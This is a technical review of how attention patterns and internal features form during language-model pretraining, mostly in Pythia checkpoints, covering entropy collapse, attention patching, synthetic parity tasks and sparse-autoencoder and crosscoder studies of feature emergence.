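Heads differ considerably even within a layer. In some matrices the entries spread out steadily, while in others they overshoot and then partly shrink back. In a few, the entries stay near their starting values for much of training before changing quickly. In head 0 of layer 12, the strongest direction peaks near step 30,000, then weakens while the second strengthens. In a few heads the stable rank never recovers.

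The collapse and partial recovery resemble the curve in *JoMA*, but the stable rank of a QK matrix doesn't measure how many tokens a head attends to. A head that attends to the first token can work with a single direction, since every query has to match the same key. A head that matches each token with earlier copies of itself needs many directions to tell tokens apart. Both can put nearly all their weight on one position. The recovery could therefore mean that heads were learning to distinguish more kinds of token while each row of attention stayed as sharp as before. The QK product also leaves out Pythia's positional rotation, so it describes only part of how a head computes its scores.

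### When sharpening destabilises training

Very sharp attention can also interfere with training. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) found that attention entropy in several kinds of transformer fell close to zero when the loss began to oscillate or diverge. They call this entropy collapse.

One experiment tested for a causal link between low attention entropy and unstable training by multiplying an image classifier's attention scores by 10. At epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, this change reduced entropy to nearly zero and made training unstable. The curvature of the loss also passed the level beyond which updates tend to overshoot. At epoch 50, the same change caused a smaller drop in entropy and the model recovered, but with lower accuracy than an undisturbed run.

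Zhai and colleagues also prove how low entropy can go for a given size of weights. Let σ be the largest singular value of the QK matrix multiplied by that of the matrix of dot products between token vectors. For a row of *T* tokens:

H ≥ ln[1 + (T − 1)e^(−L)] + L(T − 1)e^(−L) / [1 + (T − 1)e^(−L)], where L = σ√(T/(T − 1))

The right-hand side is the entropy of a row in which one token scores *L* points higher than each of the others. For 64 tokens, this minimum is 4.16 nats when σ is 0, 1.80 when σ is 5 and 0.03 when σ is 10. Large weights therefore make a collapse possible but not inevitable.

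Their remedy divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies it by a learned number. The matrix can still grow, but the learned number controls its overall scale. In a test with eight combinations of training settings, the ordinary image classifier diverged under seven, while the version with the remedy trained successfully under all eight. They also applied the remedy to every linear layer and removed some layer normalisation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect on attention.

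A more targeted method is to normalise queries and keys before taking their dot product. If both have length 1 and the model multiplies the result by *g*, one token's score can't exceed another's by more than 2*g*. This limits how sharp attention can get if *g* is fixed, but a learned *g* can grow and raise the limit.

Previous-token heads are sharp in models that train normally, so low entropy in one head is not a sign of collapse. The average attention entropy of Pythia 1.4B also levelled off well above zero. The two Pythia 410M runs with sudden jumps in loss would be good places to look for a collapse in a language model, because their checkpoints are public.

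### Which heads fit which prediction

The Pythia data suggest that attention entropy, averaged over a whole model, falls early in training and then changes little. In Pythia 1.4B, it had levelled off by about step 3,000, but many QK matrices did not reach their lowest stable rank until later, in some cases close to step 20,000. These later changes either had little effect on the sharpness of attention or sharpened it in some heads while spreading it out in others. The timing also doesn't confirm the mechanism in *Scan and Snap*, since a falling learning rate or a balance between gradient updates and weight decay could also slow changes in attention.

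Liu and colleagues found that attention scores in some heads of Pythia 12B were still spreading apart late in training, and faster than the logarithmic rate expected from plain gradient descent with fixed values. First-token heads in Pythia 1B also tended to keep their preference for the first token once they had it. Neither result shows that these heads were approaching a maximum-margin solution. Showing that would require evidence about the direction of their weights as well as the size of their scores.

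The case for attention spreading out again is the weakest. One possible example is the name-suppressing head in the 410M model from *Copying Before Suppression*, whose attention to its target more than halved after step 3,000. But the head's attention would still be sharp if the lost weight went to the first token. The corresponding head in the 160M model also lost some attention to its target, but by the end of training it attended to the target more than it had before the drop.

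## Do new abilities wait for attention patterns to be learned?

In small Pythia models, several simple abilities appear between the same two checkpoints as the attention patterns they use. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and recovered most of the improvement. They conclude that the model can't do the task until a few heads learn where to attend, even though the rest of the network is nearly ready.

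### Finding when an ability appears

The experiments use ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters, and test each ability with one prompt. The copying prompt is a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number. In the other tasks, the model has to complete a word it has already seen ("atten" followed by "tion"), continue a numbered list, or choose between two names, as in the sentences about Anna and Tom.

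They count a model as having an ability if the correct token is its most probable next token at the final checkpoint. They then use binary search to find the first checkpoint where this is true. They test a checkpoint in the middle of training, keep the half that must contain the change, and repeat. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but it works only if a model never loses an ability after gaining it. They report that this held in their experiments, but it doesn't hold for every task. Pythia 1B got worse at Xu's synthetic induction test as training went on.

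All ten runs at 160M and at 410M learned to copy, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between runs of the same size. According to a companion post, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), the probability of the correct number in one 410M run stayed near zero for most of training and then rose very quickly to about 0.6. Probability is continuous, so the jump doesn't come from counting only the top answer.

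The variation between runs extends an earlier result. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that models of the same size can split into two groups, one that performs well on a task and one that performs badly. Increasing model size then mainly raises the share of runs that succeed. If three runs in ten solve a task at one size and nine in ten at the next, average accuracy rises from 30 to 90 per cent, even though each run either solves the task or fails completely.

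Some of the apparent randomness may come from testing with only one prompt. Within a single run, copying appeared at different points in training depending on the prompt used to test it. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model learns how to copy at one point, then learns when to copy at different points for different kinds of prompt.

### Patching later patterns into the earlier checkpoint

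A patched head uses its attention pattern from a later checkpoint to average the earlier checkpoint's value vectors, and the rest of the earlier model is unchanged. Baherwani and colleagues first patch one head at a time and rank the heads by how much this raises the probability of the correct token. They then patch the top 16 together.

Before ranking heads, the paper excludes any whose attention to the first token rose at every position between the two checkpoints. This rule catches heads that were still turning into sinks, which a rule requiring the first token to have the largest weight would have missed. The paper's figures for chance overlap between sets of 16 heads imply that the exclusion left roughly 120 to 270 of the 384 heads in Pythia 410M, depending on the run.

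Many of the heads with the largest effects, especially at early checkpoints, were sinks, so patching in their patterns evidently raised the probability of the correct answer too. A head that moves its attention weight to the first token may stop adding noise to the output, so an ability could depend partly on some heads becoming inactive while others find the relevant tokens.

In the copying task, patching only a previous-token head and a head that attended to the number to be copied recovered most of the improvement. For the other three tasks, Baherwani and colleagues say that patching recovered most of the gap, but they plot the gain without giving percentages. Patching more heads recovered more of the gap.

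In the name task, attention shifted to the correct name more than it sharpened. Before the change, the last token in the prompt gave substantial weight to the wrong name, "John". Afterwards, it gave most of its weight to "Mary". A head can therefore learn a useful pattern without a large fall in entropy.

To test whether the selected heads did the same job on other text, they repeated the selection with a second copying prompt in seven of the 410M runs. On average, about 6 of the 16 heads were the same, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. The overlap ranged from 10 heads in one run to 2 in another, which is little better than chance.

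### Two tasks with a known pattern

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on two artificial tasks that do.

In the first, the sparse linear map, the input is a list of *S* random bits. Each of the *S* output bits is the parity of *s* chosen input bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. For example, if an output depends on the second, fifth and eleventh bits, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0. The choice of bits differs between outputs but stays fixed throughout a training run, so the correct attention pattern depends only on position.

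With 16 bits, 3 of them relevant to each output, the loss of a one-layer model with eight heads fell in a series of sudden drops, each from learning a single output bit. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the entropy of two heads fell sharply as they shifted from roughly uniform attention to the bits required for the output being learned. Runs with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders.

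The researchers then added a constant to every head's attention scores for the correct positions. The plateaus disappeared and the model learned almost at once. With 8 relevant bits out of 16, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with the added constant converged in under 1,000.

The second task uses cellular automata. A row of cells, each in one of four colours, changes in steps, and a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A table lists the next colour for each of the 64 combinations of three colours. Each training sequence uses one of 256 tables for 16 successive rows, so the model must attend to the right three cells and infer which table applies.

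Longer rows made the plateau longer. With rows of 512 cells, four-layer models made no progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing the scores towards the correct cells reduced the plateau to about 100 steps at every length. Changing the number of tables or colours mostly did not change the plateau's length.

Longer rows also meant fewer sequences per batch, because the number of tokens per batch was fixed. A batch of 512-cell rows contained 1/128 as many sequences as a batch of 4-cell rows and covered fewer tables, so some of the delay could come from noisier updates.

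Adding heads lowered the final loss on both tasks. With the model's total width fixed at 128, even 128 one-dimensional heads could learn the linear map, but they learned the cellular automata more slowly. The researchers attribute the benefit of more heads to each head learning patterns independently, which makes it more likely that one will find the right pattern. In the transformers that Zucchet and colleagues trained, doubling the number of heads slightly lengthened the plateau. Those models had only one position to find per sequence, whereas the linear map requires a different pattern for each of 16 outputs, so there are more patterns for extra heads to learn.

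Larger Pythia models also differ in depth and width, so we can't attribute their earlier learning to heads alone. Extra depth hurt on the linear map, where models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn within 10,000 steps. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines positions with fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the linear map about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on the cellular automata.

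### Why medium sparsity was hardest

The theory by Zucchet and colleagues predicts that models learn the most targeted attention pattern slowest, because a single relevant token takes longer to find than several copies of it. By contrast, on the linear map with 16 bits, models learned very sparse and very dense patterns but struggled when about half the bits were relevant. With 32 bits, they almost always failed unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

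The companion post attributes this to the number of possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16 but 12,870 ways to choose 8, so if a head has to search through the patterns, it has the most to search at medium sparsity.

The two tasks also differ in how much partial progress helps. In the single-token task, every copy of the relevant token contains the whole answer, so each extra copy strengthens the signal. In a parity task, the relevant bits are useful only together, because given only seven of eight relevant bits, the correct output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

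A short calculation brings the two results together. A head that attends uniformly to the input passes on only the number of 1s. The highest correlation that any function of this number can have with the parity of *s* particular bits is:

1 / √(number of ways to choose *s* bits from *S*)

| Relevant bits out of 16 | Possible patterns | Highest correlation under uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.25 |
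| 3 | 560 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.009 |
| 13 | 560 | 0.042 |
| 15 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

Medium sparsity therefore gives the weakest signal at the start of training, even if heads don't search through patterns one by one. When all 16 bits are relevant, uniform attention is already correct, and every output is the same, so the model can copy the first one after predicting it. When only one bit is relevant, the linear map resembles the single-token task, and a longer input weakens the signal in both. On this account the two findings don't conflict, because learning in both tasks is slow when uniform attention provides little information about the answer.

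The number of patterns can't be the whole explanation. There are 496 ways to choose 2 bits from 32, fewer than the 560 ways to choose 3 from 16, yet Baherwani and colleagues list only 1 and 32 relevant bits as learnable at length 32. The longer task also has twice as many outputs for the same eight heads to learn.

Parity is hard for many learning methods. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) cites a result that methods based on statistical averages need a number of queries that grows roughly as *n* to the power *k*, for *k* relevant bits out of *n*. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) trained transformers on the parity of 6 bits out of 20 and found that attention entropy kept falling while accuracy stayed flat, so a model can make progress that its accuracy does not show. Sparse attention developed when the models trained on the same data repeatedly,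 but not when they saw each example once. This may be because more varied data make the updates noisier, which makes the relevant bits harder to find, an explanation that *Sometimes less is more* (2026) proposes but does not test.

### Changing attention during training

The biased scores follow an earlier experiment by Gopalani and Hu in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. In their main task, a model receives 16 numbers and must output the first number, then the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. During the loss plateau, a one-layer, one-head model copied the first number correctly but tended to repeat one token for the rest. Its internal vectors at different positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

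Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 shortened the plateau, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. The attention layer had no softmax, so this changed the size of its output as well as its focus.

Gopalani and Hu avoided that problem in another experiment. They took the embeddings and the query and key matrices from a trained model, froze them, and trained the other parts from scratch. The plateau disappeared. It remained when they froze only the trained feed-forward layer or only the trained embeddings.

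Supplying the right attention pattern can remove a plateau even when attention isn't its only cause. In the single-token model of Zucchet and colleagues, with 256 tokens of size 64, the plateau lasts about 2,700 units of time. Solving the same equations with correct attention from the start reduces this to about 50 units, but starting with the correct mapping and uniform attention also reduces it, to about 280. The plateau in that model comes from having to learn both parts together. The mapping corresponds most closely to a head's value and output matrices, so fixing only those in Gopalani and Hu's model would be a useful comparison.

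They also found the same symptoms in language models. In the last layers of four Pythia models with 14M to 2.8B parameters, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for generated tokens rose from 0.4–0.65 before training to above 0.9 within a few steps. Many outputs repeated a single token. This resembles the plateau in the small model, but it doesn't show that slow learning of attention caused it in Pythia.

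In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on real language. BERT predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, and some of its heads learn to attend from a word to a grammatically related one, such as from a verb to its object. In three runs, this pattern appeared abruptly, and soon afterwards accuracy began to rise sharply on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. Both changes happened during a steep drop in loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, or 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens.

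To test whether the first change was needed for the second, they added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatical neighbours. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the models were trained further on each task before being tested on it.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
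|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the pattern reduced grammatical accuracy by 7 points. Encouraging it raised the loss much more than suppressing it did but left the BLiMP score unchanged, so the drop under suppression is more likely to be a specific effect on grammar than a result of the model being worse in general.

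Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they call the pattern necessary for grammatical ability. The suppressed models scored above the 0.5 that guessing would give on BLiMP, so they had learned a good deal of grammar in some other way, as the researchers acknowledge. Across ordinary runs with different seeds, the strength of grammatical attention also did not correlate with performance.

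Briefly suppressing grammatical attention slightly lowered the loss, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant in longer runs. Longer suppression could prevent the abrupt rise in grammatical attention, even after the researchers removed the penalty used to suppress it. They infer that the pattern competes with another strategy that the model can learn early. The pattern may therefore help one ability while delaying others.

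Baherwani and colleagues changed the data instead, training 160M-parameter models briefly on nested brackets or cellular automata before 5,000 steps on web text. The ability to complete a repeated word then tended to appear earlier, even after counting the extra tokens, but there was no consistent benefit for numbered lists. This evidence is preliminary because the experiment used only four seeds and results varied widely between runs.

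### Heads that help to tell word senses apart

Most of these abilities involve copying from the text, but Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied one that doesn't. A model has to use the adjective to interpret "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For 504 pairs of sentences, they measured how well the distance between the model's internal vectors for the noun predicted people's judgements of how related the two meanings were.

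In Pythia 14M, this measure rose sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000 and was close to its final level by then. Two heads in the third layer began attending from the noun to the adjective at about the same time. Changes in individual heads' attention accounted for up to 77 per cent of the variation in performance over training, but the logarithm of the step number alone accounted for about 85 per cent in the 14M model. Many quantities rise early in training and then level off, so a correlation over time is weak evidence of a link.

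Their stress tests are more informative. When they inserted words between the adjective and noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads attended mostly to "of". This head was largely a previous-token head that had seemed to specialise because the adjective always came just before the noun. The other head still attended to the adjective, but neither generalised well to sentences in which a verb determined the meaning. Pythia 410M had several heads that passed both tests.

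Rivière and Trott then set the query and key matrices of selected heads to zero, or reset them to their state at step 1. Either change removes a head's learned attention pattern but leaves its value matrix intact, so the experiment is close to the reverse of patching. In the 14M model, zeroing these matrices in the target heads reduced the performance measure by about 0.03 more than zeroing them in other heads in the same layer, a sizeable loss for a model whose final score was 0.15. One target head mattered more early in training and the other later.

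In the 410M model, the difference averaged only 0.001 and was zero in the best-performing layer. Other heads probably did similar work. The ability didn't depend on any small group of heads, though it may still have required the model to learn to attend to the adjective.

Nine further runs of the 14M model changed at similar checkpoints, and the timing was much more regular than in the copying task. The most attentive head was in the third layer in about half the runs and in the fourth in the others. Averaging over hundreds of sentence pairs would smooth out differences between prompts, so the regular timing supports the suspicion that single prompts exaggerate the randomness.

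### How far the causal claim reaches

Patching is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing because it shows that the network at the preceding checkpoint could already use the new patterns to produce the right answer. But for most of training, the preceding checkpoint is only 1,000 steps earlier, and the other components may have become ready just before then or long before. Patching the same patterns into progressively earlier checkpoints would show how long they had been the only thing missing.

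The patched pattern also depends on computation elsewhere in the newer model. An induction head, for instance, relies on information that earlier layers have added. If an earlier component improves and a later head therefore finds the right token, patching the later head's pattern transfers the benefit of both changes. The experiment then shows that the older model lacked the right attention weights, but the learning that produced them may have happened partly outside that head.

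Selecting heads by their effect on a prompt and then measuring recovery on that same prompt will overstate how well the heads work in general. The modest overlap between the heads selected for different prompts suggests that this matters. Choosing the heads on one set of prompts and patching them on another would give a fairer estimate, which could be compared with results from random sets of 16 heads.

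Patching also doesn't test whether the patterns are necessary. That requires putting the old patterns back into the newer model, or preventing heads from learning the new ones during training. Chen and colleagues prevented heads from learning them in BERT and found that the model's abilities depended partly on the patterns. The companion post calls the Pythia findings "purely observational" because the researchers couldn't vary the difficulty of the pattern in natural text. They could vary it in the artificial tasks, but the correct patterns there depend on position, and heads that select tokens by content may learn differently.

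The patching experiments covered four elementary abilities in models of up to 410 million parameters. Harder tasks may require several new computations as well as new attention patterns, and patching attention alone would then recover less.

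## When do features form over the same checkpoints?

A head that finds tokens by their content can match only what the residual stream already represents, so it also matters when those representations form. Researchers call this process "feature learning", but they use the term in two ways. In interpretability research, a feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents something, such as a plural noun, and feature learning means that such directions appear. In neural network theory, it means that training changes the internal representations themselves, rather than leaving them almost unchanged while the network learns a better way to combine them into an output.

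Theorists call these the rich and lazy regimes. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the output depends almost linearly on the change:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ denotes the starting weights, and ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how strongly each weight affects the output for the input *x*. That list stays fixed, so training only changes how much of each entry is used. Infinitely wide networks train this way under the assumptions of neural tangent kernel theory, which Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) review in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. In the rich regime, the list also changes during training.

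The two kinds of feature learning can occur separately. An untrained model already gives each token its own random vector, so a direction that responds only to "century" can exist before any learning. If training rotated every activation in a layer in the same way, and later layers adjusted to match, the activations would change but every feature would still respond to the same tokens.

### Three ways to follow a direction

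A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is active on a token, and its decoder stores each feature's direction. Training a new autoencoder on the next checkpoint produces a new list in a different order, so researchers need a way to match the features in the two lists.

One approach is to train separate autoencoders and match their features afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, pair features whose activations on the same 20,000 tokens correlate at 0.5 or higher. They count an unmatched feature as a birth or a death. This approach can create false births, because two autoencoders trained on identical activations learn partly different features.

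Suppose a feature responds to 1 per cent of tokens, and the next autoencoder replaces it with five features that each cover a fifth of those tokens. Each new feature has a correlation of about √(1/5), or 0.45, with the old one. That is below the 0.5 threshold, so the split counts as one death and five births, even if the model hasn't changed. But the same threshold can also match a new feature to an older one that responds to some of the same tokens, which would hide a birth.

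*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead starts each autoencoder from the finished one for the previous checkpoint. A feature then keeps its place in the autoencoder's list of features, and each later autoencoder needs at most a twentieth as much training data as the first. But the list has a fixed length, so a new feature has to take over an existing entry, and this can look like an old feature changing its meaning. Because each later autoencoder gets so little training, an entry may also lag behind changes in the model.

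The third method is a crosscoder, which learns one list for all the checkpoints together. It combines the activations from every checkpoint into a single strength *f*ᵢ(x) for each feature on each token, then rebuilds the activation at checkpoint *t* as:

f₁(x)d₁,ₜ + f₂(x)d₂,ₜ + … + bₜ

Here *b*ₜ is a constant vector. The direction *d*ᵢ,ₜ can differ between checkpoints, and its length shows how strongly the feature is present at each one. A penalty on using features pushes this length towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help, so a feature's birth appears as a rise in length from near zero. Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation by training simple classifiers to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The classifier's error tended to be smaller when the feature's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

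The crosscoder uses the same strengths for all checkpoints, so a feature that gradually comes to respond to different tokens may need two entries, which appear as a death and a birth. Sharing strengths can also make a feature seem to form earlier than it did. If the early vectors for "keys" and "dogs" happen to overlap, a later plural-noun feature can help slightly to reconstruct them, which gives it some length at checkpoints where the model had no general representation of plurals.

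The choice of checkpoints also affects how many features appear to peak early. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a crosscoder to the weights of Pythia's unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. In the 1B model, 24 per cent of features peaked early and then decayed. Leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 reduced this to 0.02 per cent.

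### Features that appear around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues recorded the early checkpoints in the most detail. They trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia 160M and of Pythia 6.9B, using 32 checkpoints that include all 20 before step 10,000. The features they found fall mostly into two groups. Some exist from random initialisation, drop and recover around step 128, and then gradually decay. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at different times after that, some abruptly and some slowly.

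Most features in the later group were present at more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints, which is about as many as their late start allows. Eleven of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present at only 21, or 66 per cent.

The loss had already fallen a long way before step 1,000. Ge and colleagues found that the model's predictions quickly matched the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens, and that the loss approached the lowest value achievable with those statistics alone. They therefore divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. "Feature" here means an interpretable direction, so the term doesn't imply that the network was in the lazy regime during the statistical phase.

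More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme), and the ratings correlated with peak time at 0.31. Timing therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in complexity. In the 6.9B model, features that depend on the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

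Xu and colleagues found a similar order using autoencoders carried forward from one checkpoint to the next in three sizes of Pythia and two GPT-2 models. Features for single tokens were present from the start, as expected with random token vectors. Features for broader concepts developed gradually. One feature in the 410M model at first responded to "firm" both as an adjective and as a word for a company, but by the end the examples that activated it most strongly were all about companies.

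The score for a feature's development is based on the 25 examples that most strongly activate that feature in the finished model. At every checkpoint, the score is the average cosine similarity between the activations for these examples, minus the average for random examples. For concept features, the score started low, rose smoothly and levelled off.

The smooth curves show that examples grouped together at the end of training become similar gradually. They can't show features that formed and later disappeared, because the examples come from the finished model. The score also fails when all activations become alike. In one small GPT-2 model, the similarity between random examples was briefly near 1 early in training, so the score could not rise much above zero and showed a false dip.

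To check that their method hadn't caused the pattern, Xu and colleagues also trained the autoencoders backwards from the final checkpoint and got much the same curves. This is a useful check on the features' directions but a weaker one on the similarity score. The score uses the model's own activations, so the intermediate autoencoders don't affect it once the examples are fixed.

### About fifty features that last

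Stecher and colleagues make the strongest claim about early features. They argue that the first 1 per cent of training largely fixes a small group of features, and that the others organise around this group. They trained separate autoencoders on four layers each of Pythia 160M and 410M, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They report that features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times as fast in the first 1,000 steps as afterwards.

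There is no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so the birth rate for this interval is an average and can't show when within it the features formed. The unequal intervals also exaggerate the fall in births per step. If imperfect matching produced the same number of false births at every comparison, the first 1,000 steps would contain one batch of them and the remaining 142,000 steps would contain five. Births per step would appear to fall 28-fold without any change in the model.

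However, the published counts suggest that feature births became rarer. Each count is the number of pairs of a new feature and a token that activates it. The count for the 160M model fell from 1.29 million in the first interval to 154,000 in the second, even though the second was nine times as long. The count for the 410M model fell from 1.41 million to 287,000.

A feature counts as persistent if it can be matched across at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The 160M model has 51 such features and the 410M model has 49. At step 1,000, 73 per cent of the 160M model's persistent features and 59 per cent of the 410M model's were already present. These percentages are high partly because the definition excludes any feature that forms after step 40,000, too late to appear at four checkpoints. Requiring all six checkpoints raises the 160M model's figure to 100 per cent, but only because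 a feature must then be present at step 1,000 to qualify.

The autoencoders had very little training. They ran for 4,000 steps with batches of 64, or 256,000 activations, although an appendix gives 128,000. By comparison, Ge and colleagues used 800 million tokens. The 160M model has 49,152 features per layer, so even 256,000 activations is only about five per feature. The number of persistent features is still fairly repeatable. Stecher and colleagues report that it changed by at most 12 per cent with other random seeds, and they also ran a control with more training.

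They also ignore any feature that is active on fewer than 1 in 200 tokens. That leaves 2,408 active features at the end of training in the 160M model, about 1 per cent of the total. A feature for one uncommon word or a specialised topic would usually fall below the cutoff, so the results concern broad features and provide little evidence about when narrow ones form.

To test whether the persistent features matter, Stecher and colleagues removed them from all four layers at once. They compared the rise in loss, in nats, with that from removing similar numbers of other features:

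| Features removed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| In a similar position in the hierarchy, but less persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| With no narrower features beneath them | −0.01 | 0.24 |

Persistent features had the largest effect in both models. The difference from less persistent features is clear at 410M but uncertain at 160M, where the 95 per cent intervals overlap (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90).

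According to an appendix, 19 of the 51 persistent features in the 160M model respond mainly to material such as broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing only these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, though the interval is very wide (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which have recognisable meanings, raised it by 0.001. The ablation is therefore poor evidence that the finished model depends on early features for grammar or discourse.

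Early firing patterns give some indication of which features will last. In the 160M model, a simple classifier using measurements from step 1,000 ranked a future persistent feature above another feature about 80 per cent of the time. Only 4 of its top 37 candidates were correct, though this was about nine times the success rate of random choice.

### Does meaning settle before direction?

At step 1,000, the persistent features already fired in patterns that resembled their final ones, but their directions were nearly unrelated to their final directions. Stecher and colleagues conclude that a feature's function settles before its direction. Xu and colleagues also found that directions kept drifting after a feature's meaning had stabilized. In the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues, most features' directions before about step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their directions afterward, and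 the directions rotated more slowly from then on.

These results all indicate that a feature's direction can move while its meaning stays the same, but none fairly tests which of the two is more stable. Matching by correlation selects features with stable firing patterns and doesn't require stable directions. A crosscoder gives each feature one set of activation strengths for all checkpoints, so little besides its direction can change. Xu and colleagues measure drift after judging a feature's meaning to be stable. A fairer test would also match features by direction and measure how much their firing patterns changed.

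Stecher and colleagues also replaced the persistent features' directions in the finished models with those from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 nats at 160M and 0.61 at 410M, slightly more than when they removed the features. They take this as evidence that later training of the directions accounts for most of the features' importance. But the rest of the network had changed too, and its later layers no longer used the old directions, so a rotation of the whole representation would produce the same result.

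### Changes in the representations themselves

Researchers can measure feature learning in the second sense by running the same text through two checkpoints and comparing the hidden states directly. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut did this in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) for the middle layers of three models with about 1 billion parameters. In Pythia 1B, the main shift came between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (steps 64 to 2,000). Over the same period, accuracy on subject–verb agreement in BLiMP, the test of paired sentences, rose from near 50 per cent to above 90.

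The activations in OLMo 1B also kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens, although accuracy mostly stopped improving after 33 billion. Crosscoders fitted to three Pythia checkpoints at a time suggest some of what changes during training. At 1 billion tokens, features important for agreement included detectors for fragments such as "-ans" and for the word "woman". By 4 billion there was a feature for plural nouns that describe people, and by the end of training there were others for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs.

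With only three checkpoints, these crosscoders can show that a feature was important at one and not another, but not precisely when it formed. They also measure importance as each checkpoint's share of a feature's total effect on the task, so a feature could exist at all three checkpoints but have a low share early on because the model wasn't using it for agreement yet.

Another weakness of cosine similarity between hidden states is that it counts a harmless rotation as a change. He et al. avoid this by training a new linear classifier, called a probe, at each checkpoint to read a particular fact from the final hidden states. In Pythia 6.9B, a probe for whether the subject was singular or plural was almost perfect by step 512. The model's own predictions of "is" or "are" were still at chance, and decoding the same states with the unembedding matrix from any other intermediate checkpoint did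 no better.

The same gap appeared in every set of agreement sentences for which a probe on the untrained model had been near chance. Training had therefore added new information to the hidden states in a form that a linear classifier could read. A model that kept its original representations and only refitted its output would not show this gap. The gap is good evidence for feature learning in the second sense, but it does not directly test the lazy approximation. A direct test would require comparing the gradients ∇f at different checkpoints.

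A model also can't express a distinction until its unembedding matrix separates the relevant words. He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of this matrix. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the step at which the matrix's typical feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. The matrix caught up with the hidden states sooner, but the final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. Dating a feature by the model's answers can therefore give a later date than when the information became available inside the model.

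Representations can also change abruptly late in training. In layer 11 of Pythia 160M, Stecher and colleagues found that the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. Training the final autoencoder on ten times as much data barely changed the count, so insufficient autoencoder training doesn't explain the drop.

The activations had become concentrated in fewer directions. Their effective rank fell from 84 to 28 over the same interval and reached 13 by the end. Effective rank is calculated like the effective number of attended tokens, but from the share of variance in each direction. Validation loss kept improving, so many features can appear to die because the activations have changed shape in a way that an autoencoder can't represent well, rather than because information has been lost.

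### Where the timelines agree

The studies measure different things, but several place a large change in the first 2 per cent of Pythia's training:

| Study | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bayazit and colleagues | Middle-layer activations and agreement accuracy, 1B | Steps 64 to 2,000 |
| He and colleagues | Unembedding matrix, 160M, 1B and 6.9B | Steps 512 to 1,600 |
| Ge and colleagues | Most new features begin to form, 160M and 6.9B | Around step 1,000 |
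| Stecher and colleagues | Most persistent broad features present, 160M and 410M | By step 1,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | Concept features partly formed, 410M | Steps 5,000 to 11,000 in their examples |

The dates are approximate because Pythia has few checkpoints around step 1,000. The studies also share the same few training runs, so a peculiarity of Pythia's training could affect all their results. One such peculiarity may be the learning rate, which rises until step 1,430 and then declines. Halving this warm-up period in the 31M model did not move the typical peak of the unembedding features, but this was a single run and did not test features elsewhere in the network.

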